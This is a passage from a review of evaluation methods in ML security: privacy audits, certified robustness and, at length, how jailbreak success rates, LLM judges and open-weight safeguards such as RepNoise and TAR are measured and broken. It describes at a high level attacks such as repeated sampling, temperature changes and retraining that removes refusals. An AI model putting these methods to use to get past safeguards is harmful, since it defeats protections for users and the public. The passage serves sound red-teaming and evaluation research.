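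Clean data creates a different risk when the attack is weak. If the attack has an AUC of 0.51 before unlearning and 0.50 afterwards, the result is compatible with both perfect unlearning and no unlearning. An evaluator first has to show that the attack works on the model before unlearning, just as an attack on a classifier should succeed when the defence is removed. Canaries make this easier because the evaluator can choose records that the model is likely to memorise, and repeating a record also helps. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the share of arXiv papers they could identify at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight. The trend is clear, although the estimates for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each.

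Unlearning tests also need a control for ordinary forgetting. Banaei and colleagues scored their documents at 24 points during training. Documents from the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of training, although nobody had tried to remove them. Many unlearning methods train the model further, so some of the drop in an attack's success might have happened with any further training. To attribute the drop to the method, an evaluator would have to compare the method with the same amount of ordinary training on other data.

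## Mathematical guarantees and the audits that check them

A proof of differential privacy holds against every attacker, but it covers an algorithm on paper, with exact arithmetic and batches drawn in a particular way. The program that trains the model may differ slightly from that algorithm. Proofs of robustness have the same weakness. To check a program's privacy, researchers run a privacy audit, in which they attack the program and compare the result with the stated guarantee.

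### From an attack to a bound on epsilon

Differential privacy limits an attack's true positive rate (TPR) at any given false positive rate (FPR). An auditor measures both rates and solves the inequality for $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

The auditor gets the rates by training many models with a canary in the data and many without it, then running a membership inference attack such as LiRA on each. Suppose the attack classifies the canary as a member for 20% of the models trained on it and 1% of those that weren't. With $\delta$ near zero, $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 20\approx3.0$. A developer who claimed $\varepsilon=1$ would be wrong, because $\varepsilon=1$ allows a true positive rate of at most $e\times1\%\approx2.7\%$.

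This assumes the measured rates are exact. In practice, auditors compute a confidence interval for each rate and use the low end for true positives and the high end for false positives. The table shows the result for the same example, using Clopper–Pearson intervals (a standard method for proportions) and 95% confidence overall.

| Models with the canary, and as many without | True and false positives | TPR at least | FPR at most | $\varepsilon$ at least |
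| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 and 1 | 12.7% | 5.4% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 and 10 | 17.6% | 1.8% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 and 100 | 19.2% | 1.2% | 2.8 |

The claim of 1 survives an audit with 100 models of each kind but not one with 1,000.

### A batch size counted twice

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its inventors had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with $\varepsilon=0.21$, which seemed to beat the best earlier work by a factor of 30.

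The auditors took one test image, gave it a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and added it to the 60,000 training images. They trained 100,000 models with this canary and 100,000 without. The attack simply answered "member" if the model's loss on the canary was below 2.64. It produced 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. With 174 false positives, the claimed guarantee allows only about 216 true positives. Even at a confidence level above 99.99999%, the measured rates imply $\varepsilon>2.79$, more than ten times the claim. (The auditors say that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute 0.21 with 99% confidence.)

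The cause was a mistake about batch size. The noise in private training has to match the *sensitivity*, the most that one record can change the result. The program averaged the loss over each batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's contribution by 4,096 before clipping. It then divided by 4,096 again when calculating the sensitivity, so it added 4,096 times too little noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other projects. With the right amount of noise, the model was significantly less accurate, so at least part of the reported advance came from the bug.

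Re-running the code would not have revealed any of this, because the released code reproduced the paper faithfully and $\varepsilon$ was calculated without using the trained model. But the release made the audit much easier, and the inventors accepted the result.

An audit of this kind shows that something is wrong but not where. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, describe a tool that looks inside the program:

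1. Run the program on a dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise.
2. Run it again on a dataset that differs in one record, but replace the output of each noisy step with the recorded one.
3. Compare everything else. Any later value that still differs has used private data without protection.
4. Compare the inputs to each noisy step between the two runs. If they differ by more than the stated sensitivity, the program adds too little noise.

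The basic version needs no statistics, and a check like step 4 should catch the batch-size mistake. The tool found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. According to Cebere and colleagues, most violations come from the way programs combine standard components, not from the components themselves. These findings are good evidence that such bugs are common in widely used code, though they don't show how much information each bug leaks.

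### Random sampling on paper, shuffling in practice

A program can also break its guarantee without having a bug. Most proofs for DP-SGD assume *Poisson subsampling*, where each record has an independent chance of entering the batch at each training step. Since a record affects only the steps that include it, and the attacker doesn't know which steps those are, the algorithm needs less noise. Programs usually shuffle the dataset and split it into batches of equal size instead, which is faster.

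When Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD in 2016, they mentioned the difference between shuffling and independent (Poisson) sampling, and assumed independent sampling because it made the analysis easier. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) says it is common to shuffle but report the $\varepsilon$ for Poisson subsampling. Many large implementations still use shuffling, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026).

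Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much difference this can make. For one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with $\delta=10^{-6}$ and a noise level of 0.5 times the clipping length, they found:

| How the program forms batches | $\varepsilon$ |
| --- | --- |
| Poisson subsampling | below 1.96 |
| Shuffling | above 10.994 |
| Fixed order, no shuffling | about 10.997 |

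Shuffling provided almost no protection at this noise level because, when batches have a fixed size, an attacker can use other people's records to locate the target record. Suppose each batch has 100 places and the attacker knows every record except the target. If the noisy result of one step looks like the sum of only 99 known records, the target must have the remaining place, and the attacker can concentrate on that step. Under Poisson subsampling, batch sizes vary at random, so a missing known record doesn't indicate where the target is.

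The calculation uses artificial data in which all the other records push in the opposite direction to the target, and it covers only one pass. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to many passes. The researchers audited a simplified form of DP-SGD with each of 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models, simulating ten million runs. In two-thirds of the combinations, the audit gave a substantially higher $\varepsilon$ than the Poisson calculation. The table shows four of the largest gaps for individual datasets.

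| Dataset whose settings they used | $\varepsilon$ from the Poisson calculation | $\varepsilon$ at least, from the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

An $\varepsilon$ of 3 limits an attacker's true positive rate to about 20 times the false positive rate. At 12.73 the limit is more than 300,000 times, which gives no protection in practice. These figures apply to an attacker who controls the gradients of all the records and sees every step. They refute the stated guarantee, since differential privacy is supposed to hold even against such an attacker, but they don't show that an ordinary user of the published models could identify anyone.

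Shuffling can also be implemented incorrectly. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code for non-private training and found about 290 files, or 2.6%, that formed the batches first and then shuffled only their order. In private training, the same mistake raised the audited $\varepsilon$ to 1.00 when the Poisson calculation gave 0.1.

### Why tuning uses up privacy

The $\varepsilon$ in a paper usually covers one training run, but researchers seldom train only once. They try several learning rates, clipping lengths and batch sizes, using the private data again in each trial, and then publish the best model.

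In the simplest case, $\delta$ is zero, and one person's record can change the probability of any outcome of a single run by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For a given series of outcomes from $k$ runs, the factors multiply:

$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon}\times e^{\varepsilon}\times\dots\times e^{\varepsilon}}_{k\text{ runs}}=e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

If a search takes twenty runs with $\varepsilon=1$ each, adding their privacy losses gives a combined guarantee of $\varepsilon=20$, which is much weaker than the guarantee for a single run. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the $\varepsilon$ of the last run alone does not cover the search.

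The choice of the best model can itself reveal information about the data, even if the other 19 are deleted. Suppose a learning rate of 0.1 beats 0.2 only when a certain patient's record is in the data. Anyone who knows this can tell from the published learning rate whether the record was used, without access to the model. If researchers compare the models by their exact accuracy on private records, without adding noise, even the total of 20 doesn't cover the comparison. They can avoid this privacy loss by tuning on public data. Otherwise, they have to choose among the models with a private method and count both that choice and all the runs in the reported $\varepsilon$.

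An ordinary audit won't detect that a guarantee leaves out the privacy loss from tuning, because it repeats only the final training run with the settings fixed. To measure that loss, an auditor would have to repeat the whole search many times, with and without the canary in the training data.

### What a passed audit is worth

An audit can refute a guarantee but cannot confirm one. If the audit finds an $\varepsilon$ above the claimed value, the claim is false, apart from a small, known chance of error. A lower value may mean that the program is sound or that the attack is weak. Differential privacy also covers every possible dataset and record, while an audit tests only a few. Tramèr and colleagues point out that failing to expose a leak with their mislabelled digit would not have confirmed the model's privacy.

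The shuffling experiments show how a false guarantee can pass an audit. Annamalai and colleagues also audited real networks trained on pictures of clothing, with batches of 100 and a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1. An attacker who could insert the canary's gradient and one more gradient in each batch got a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of about 3.5. An attacker who could insert only the canary's gradient did not get a bound above the claimed value in any setting they tried. Earlier researchers had used this weaker attacker to audit DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling and had got close to the true $\varepsilon$, so its failure here could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the guarantee held.

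The number of models also limits what an audit can detect. An attack on a program that publishes its training data would never make a mistake. But with 1,000 models of each kind, the confidence intervals would still allow a false positive rate of 0.37%, so the audit could only show that $\varepsilon$ is at least 5.6. The program would pass if its developer had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 8.

Thousands of training runs take too much compute for large models, so recent audits use only one. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the run, and the attacker then guesses the flips. If $\delta$ is zero, the guarantee limits the chance of guessing one flip correctly to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 73% for $\varepsilon=1$. Using one run gives a looser lower bound on $\varepsilon$. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*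 (2025) notes that for some algorithms this bound seems to stay below the true value however large the audit.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves the statistics and gets lower bounds for DP-SGD at 63–84% of the theoretical $\varepsilon$. It also catches errors that earlier one-run audits missed. Its test cases include noise calculated for half the clipping length actually used. But if the audit's bound is 84% of the true $\varepsilon$, a faulty program could exceed its claimed $\varepsilon$ by nearly a fifth without the audit detecting it. At 63%, it could exceed the claim by more than half.

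Audits of language models can be far looser. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a bound of 0.086 in one setting, for a model with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 5. Treating 0.086 as the model's real leakage would be the same mistake as treating accuracy under a weak attack as robustness.

Audits can also overestimate the lower bound on $\varepsilon$. The auditor has to choose a score threshold above which the attack labels an example a "member", and many auditors try a range of thresholds and report the one that gives the highest $\varepsilon$. If each threshold had a 5% chance of giving a bound that is too high, the chance that at least one of 20 independent thresholds did so would be $1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$. Thresholds applied to the same scores are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller.

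*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results of earlier audits and found that bounds chosen this way exceeded the theoretical $\varepsilon$ up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower. An auditor can get a valid bound by choosing the threshold on separate models, as Tramèr and colleagues did with 2,000 models that they then discarded. The auditor can also divide the permitted error among the thresholds, so that with 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%.

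The 2024 shuffling audit also reported the best threshold, a practice that its first author and others now criticise. Its main finding is safe, because a correction would have to change the ratio of the two rates by a factor of about 17,000 to bring 12.73 down to 3.00. The CIFAR-10 result is doubtful, since a factor of 1.2 would remove the gap between 6.39 and 6.24.

### Certified robustness and rounding errors

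For adversarial examples, the counterpart of a privacy proof is a *certificate*. Given an image, a certification method returns a radius $R$ and a guarantee that no change of length $R$ or less will alter the model's answer. "Length" here usually means ordinary straight-line distance, not the largest change to any one colour value. For a linear classifier, which answers according to the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, the radius is the distance from the image to the boundary between the two answers:

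$$R=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

With $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and $x=(3,4)$, this gives a radius of $|25-5|/5=4$. Neural networks have no simple formula like this, so methods for them usually calculate a radius that is smaller than the true one but safe. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of the image and gives a guarantee that may fail with a small stated probability.

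The survey *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* measures *certified accuracy*, a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It counts an image as not robust if the method fails or takes longer than 60 seconds. The bound holds only if the certificates are correct.

The proofs behind these guarantees assume real numbers, but computers round. Suppose the true radius is 2/3 and a computer that keeps three decimals stores it as 0.667. An input change of length 0.6668 is then within the certified radius but can still alter the model's answer. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) searches for such cases with an attack that finds the shortest way to the decision boundary, then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers at the edge of the certified radius. If the certificates were correct, the attack's success rate would be 0%, or close to it for randomised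 smoothing.

| What they attacked | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | up to about 50% |
| Linear classifiers of handwritten digits | up to 23.2% |
| Small network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% |
| Small network, mixed-integer programming | 15.8% |
| Randomised smoothing, 0.1% failure allowed | up to 21.1% |

These tests measured the length of each change with ordinary computer arithmetic, which may have rounded the length down. When Jin and colleagues used an upper bound on the length instead, the rates fell to about 5% for the random classifiers and at most 0.16% for the digit classifiers. They did not repeat the neural-network tests this way. In one of their examples, the rounding error was in the thirteenth decimal place, so an attacker gains almost nothing from it. The experiments still show that the software can certify false statements. In classifiers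 built with extreme values, the error in the radius reached about 1,000.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't work in general, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards. The lower limit of the final interval is a safe radius. This reduced the attack success rate against random linear classifiers to 0%.

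Few people check the verifiers themselves, because nobody knows the right answers for ordinary networks. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) explains that when no verifier finds a counterexample, benchmarks assume the verifiers are correct and count the case as robust. It offers test networks whose robustness is proved separately, which is the reverse of planting an adversarial example to test an attack.

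### A failed attempt to repeat certified results

Anyone with working software can recheck a certificate. *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (Moulton, McCully and Hastings, 2024) tried to repeat the results of the certified-robustness survey with VeriGauge, the survey's own toolkit.

Several required packages were no longer available or no longer worked on current systems. The toolkit needed a version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that did not run on recent versions of Python, and it couldn't use the team's new graphics card. The team found an older computer with the same model of card that the survey used. The tests then ran out of memory. After the team added 64 GB of disk space as extra memory, a test tried to reserve 18.5 GB on a graphics card that had 8 GB. In the end, 16 of the original tests ran, more or less successfully.

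The team compared one set of results in detail, for five versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits.

| Version | Published clean accuracy | Repeated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 95.05% | 95% |
| Adv1 | 98.00% | 98% |
| Cadv1 | 96.89% | 96% |
| Adv3 | 83.27% | 78% |
| Cadv3 | 35.87% | 28% |

Moulton and colleagues call some of these differences profound and think they point to possible weaknesses under stronger attacks. The figures don't support this conclusion, because they are accuracies on unaltered images. The repeated values are all whole percentages, as they would be if the test had used only 100 images. In that case, the standard errors for the last two rows would be about 4 and 5 points, and chance could explain both differences.

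The study is much better evidence about software than about certificates, because the team did not compare any certified radius or certified accuracy with the published value. It therefore did not test whether the survey's certificates hold. The study is also a single case, and a later section covers how often published code runs.

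## Language-model safeguards measured again under changed settings

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway, and the *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which this works. This rate depends on the safeguard, but also on which requests the researchers chose, how many attempts they allowed, which model version and settings they used, and who decided whether an answer was harmful.

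The biggest difference from image classifiers is in deciding whether an attack succeeded. With an image classifier, anyone can check this, and a weak attack can only make the model look too robust. With chatbots, researchers usually leave the decision to another language model, known as the *judge*, which may label a harmless answer harmful. The measured success rate can therefore be too high as well as too low, and a stronger attack doesn't correct the judge's errors.

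### Which requests count as harmful

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack's success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the definition of success, the population of requests and the conditions of the attack. If two rates estimate different probabilities, comparing them is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

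Chu and colleagues tested chatbots with 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. In the political activities category, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But when Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category, they found only one where answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Answering a permitted question isn't a safeguard failure, so the high success rate is poor evidence that the safeguards are weak.

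Requests can also be repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, ask for bomb-making instructions. Most sets are also small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at 100 to 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%, which is too wide to rank most competing defences.

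### One attempt or fifty

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=5\%$ and $K=50$, this is 92%. One paper could report 5% and another 92% for the same model and the same attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack far more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, an older automated attack. For the new attack, they generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For GCG, they generated one answer. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. Readers therefore can't tell from the two success rates which attack is better.

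The new attack varied the model's sampling settings. One of these, *temperature*, controls how randomly a chatbot picks each word. Huang and colleagues concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers per request at each setting, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature.

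An extreme invented case shows how this can happen. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so suppose that 20% of requests always succeed and 80% never do. The success rate is then 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. At a high temperature, suppose that every request succeeds on 20% of attempts. The success rate is still 20% with one attempt, but it is practically 100% with 49.

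Sampling settings can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Beyer and colleagues report that most robustness studies use *greedy* generation, where the model always picks the most probable word. Real chatbots rarely do this, so a model that refuses under greedy generation may still comply in a substantial share of ordinary conversations.

Repeating an unchanged request is such a strong attack that Chouldechova and colleagues want every new jailbreak compared with it. They sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, unchanged, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of 31% for a single attempt with unchanged requests and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts. Most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the number of attempts. The comparison is rough because the two teams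 used different judges.

The 83% may also be too high, because every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, the measured success rate after 50 attempts per request is about 40%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a large effect of this kind when sending unchanged requests many times. The success rate was 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted, 50% with a stricter judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review, so repetition did get some harmful answers.

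Testing thousands of attempts per request takes a lot of compute. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a method by Feng and colleagues that predicts the success rate for 1,000 attempts from the results of 100, using a statistical model of how the chance of success varies between requests. The judge's mistakes still affect the prediction.

### What the judge gets wrong

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. Write TPR for the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR for the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. For one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

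$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose two systems with different safeguards both fail on 30% of requests, and the judge never flags a harmless answer. The judge detects 90% of the first system's failures and 50% of the second's, perhaps because the second system writes in an unusual style. The measured failure rates are $0.9\times30\%=27\%$ and $0.5\times30\%=15\%$. The second safeguard seems to stop almost half of the attacks that get past the first, although the two are equally good.

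Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not necessarily reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first system, and 90% and 30% from the second.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences about which source was safer by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A defence that taught a model to apologise and then comply might therefore get a good score.

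Souly and colleagues measured how far common judges overcount. They collected answers from four models to 60 forbidden requests under 17 jailbreaks, and five people rated how useful each answer would be to someone with harmful intentions. The median ratings for 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, served as the correct scores for nine automated judges. Two of the nine were versions of their own judge, StrongREJECT, which computes

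$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A fluent answer with no specific or convincing information scores 0, the same as a refusal. The table shows six of the judges. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks with the human ranking for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

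| Judge | Average error | Correlation with human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, scoring instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Searching for refusal phrases overcounted successful jailbreaks and tended to reverse their ranking. Souly and colleagues found a likely reason when they ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. Counting non-refusals therefore often gives the highest scores to attacks that produce nonsense.

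Part of the 0.48 error arises because the phrase search checks for refusals, while the human raters judged usefulness. Someone testing whether refusal training has failed may reasonably count a useless answer as a failure, because a more capable model might have given a useful one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested four common judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. The labelled answers came from four open-weight models, attacked with 100 HarmBench requests and five methods. But people labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result doesn't apply to chatbot answers in general.

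A judge can do well on a typical set of answers and still be wrong about most of those it flags. If 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, a judge that flags 90% of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones will flag 90 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless answers | 198 | 9,702 |

The judge classifies 98% of all answers correctly, but only 31% of the 288 it flags. Attacks that make many attempts produce this kind of mixture of answers. Schwinn and colleagues tested one that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and found that such attacks benefit from false alarms unusually often.

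They suggest multiplying the measured rate by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. In the example, this turns 2.9% into 0.9%, close to the true 1%. The corrected figure is slightly too low because it ignores the ten harmful answers the judge missed. If the judge missed half of all harmful answers, the correction would be much less accurate and would favour any defence whose failures are hard to recognise.

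The two studies also define harm differently. Schwinn and colleagues told labellers to count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. StrongREJECT gives such an answer a low score if it is vague or unconvincing, so no judge can match both sets of labels.

More recent work supports StrongREJECT as a reasonable default. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared judges with human labels on two datasets, and StrongREJECT did well on both. Judges that split the decision into parts agreed with people better than judges that made a single overall judgement. But *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence, found that different judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated, and it reports its results under several judges.

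### Details of the set-up

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 requests against one Llama 3.1 model and changed small details, such as how the software formats a conversation. Five reasonable set-ups gave success rates from 71% to 85%. Storing the model's parameters with less numerical precision accounted for 6 of those 14 points. With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance may explain some of the spread. Chance can't explain the 47% from a sixth set-up, which left out the standard instructions at the start of each conversation. In another test, on a Llama 2 model, mishandling an invisible character reduced the success rate from 91% to 63%, a drop that a defence paper with the same bug would have wrongly reported as protection.

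Beyer and colleagues also ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored all 5.27 million answers with two popular judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's. The stricter StrongREJECT judge gave lower success rates, as expected. The difference between the judges varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so the choice of judge could change the rankings. They had no human labels for these answers, so they can't say which judge was more accurate.

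They do have human results for one comparison, between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guan and colleagues tested both models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests in 2024.

| Who judged | o1, safe answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safe answers | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| People | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The automated judge rated both models less safe than people did, and the difference was much larger for Claude. A lead of nearly 9 points shrank to 2, which could easily be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues estimated the first row from a chart and did not use a paired test such as McNemar's. A paired test might give a different p-value, but the lead would still be 2 points. Beyer and colleagues add that Guan and colleagues' overall conclusions still hold because of larger internal tests.

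Beyer and colleagues also present the case for tolerating some of this noise. Attacks on language models take a lot of compute, so small sets of requests let more researchers take part, and a large effect shows up even with 50 requests. Image generation also advanced quickly despite flawed metrics. These are reasonable arguments for small studies that look for large effects, but they are much weaker for a table that ranks ten defences a few points apart, particularly if the judge's errors differ between defences.

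### Safeguards on models that anyone can retrain

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train the model further, and a little extra training is often enough to remove its refusals. Some researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two of these safeguards, mostly within the limits their inventors had set.

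One safeguard, RepNoise, tries to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful questions. Its inventors reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of such questions after being trained on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other, TAR, tries to remove knowledge that could help with weapons. Qi and colleagues tested the version that targets knowledge about biological weapons, using a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%.

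They began with the inventors' own models, code and settings. For RepNoise, the only change was to shuffle the training data, so that repeated runs would differ. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

| Safeguard | Originally reported | Worst of five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RepNoise | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | About as harmful as the unprotected model, at two of three training speeds |
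| TAR, three attacks | Two had no effect, one raised accuracy to about 45% | Accuracy above 60% for all three, close to the original model |

With shuffling switched off, the RepNoise code reproduced the published numbers, and the published TAR figures lay within the range of the five runs. Someone who re-ran the code once with the same seed would have confirmed both claims. But an attacker can repeat the training and keep the best model. If one run in five breaks a safeguard, five runs have a 67% chance of breaking it at least once.

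Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a standard training library instead of the inventors' code, or made minor changes to the training schedule. An early version of TAR failed without any attack. The model's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% when the questions came in its normal chat format and people or another model read the answer from its full reply. A later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

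Retraining on data without the restricted material also restored much of the lost ability in both models. The safeguards had apparently made the information harder to use without removing it, so "unlearning" was the wrong description. As with the privacy defences that Torp and colleagues studied, the inventors' explanation of how the safeguards worked needed to be tested separately.

The TAR paper tested 28 attacks and reported the average result, which hid the safeguard's main weakness. Most of the attacks were variations on one method, and only two used another common training method that largely broke the safeguard. If, for example, 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 27.9%. That looks like almost complete protection, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

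Others have since built shared tests for such safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models under the same rules. *TamperTest* measures a model's safety throughout retraining, whereas earlier tests usually measured it only before and after. It can therefore distinguish a safeguard that fails immediately from one that forces the attacker to do much more training.

### Protection against ordinary misuse

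*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to 12 recent language-model defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority.

A safeguard that fails such a test may still be useful. Most people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous won't spend days searching for a way around a refusal. Qi and colleagues accept that protection against weaker threats can have practical value. For example, a company that retrains a model for customer service may remove its refusals by accident, and a safeguard that prevents this is useful. The researchers compare claims of limited protection to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes.

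The success rate for one attempt under normal settings may be the most relevant figure for a claim about ordinary misuse, but its importance depends on the number of users. If a service receives a million harmful requests a month and 5% succeed, it gives 50,000 harmful answers a month, even if none of its users are determined attackers.

The line between ordinary and determined attackers is also less clear for open-weight models. One skilled person can remove a safeguard and publish the altered model for anyone to download, but a company that hosts its own model can respond when a jailbreak becomes public. A claim about ordinary misuse of an open-weight model should therefore either explain why altered copies would not spread or be limited to accidental damage.

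Anyone who makes a limited claim has to state the limits as precisely as a safe's rating does. The studies above suggest that a report should include:

- **The threat model.** For a language model, this includes the attacker's tools, changes to the model, number of attempts and amount of computing. The tests should include adaptive attacks within those limits.
- **Success by number of attempts.** A curve from one attempt to many lets readers choose the figure that fits their situation. The same curve for unchanged requests shows what repetition achieves alone.
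- **Worst results as well as averages.** This includes the spread across random seeds.
- **The judge's errors for each model and attack.** Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand. That is enough to find a badly biased judge, but not to measure a false alarm rate of 1%, which matters when an attack makes thousands of attempts.
- **Refusals of harmless requests.** A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.
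- **The exact set-up.** Readers need the model version, its standing instructions, the sampling settings and the numerical precision. Companies often update hosted models without notice, so the date of the test matters too.

Researchers should also record every attempt and answer, so that others can score them again with a different judge or number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

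## Surveys of published papers and the rules conferences set

A re-test like the one of RepNoise and TAR can show that particular evaluations were unreliable, but not how common the problem is. To measure this, researchers list known mistakes, called *pitfalls*, and check many published papers for them. Conferences try to prevent some of these mistakes with rules about what authors must submit.

### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

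In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers published over about ten years at the four leading security conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security. The papers apply machine learning to tasks such as detecting malware and finding vulnerable code. None is about defences against adversarial examples or membership inference, so the survey is only indirect evidence about such defences.

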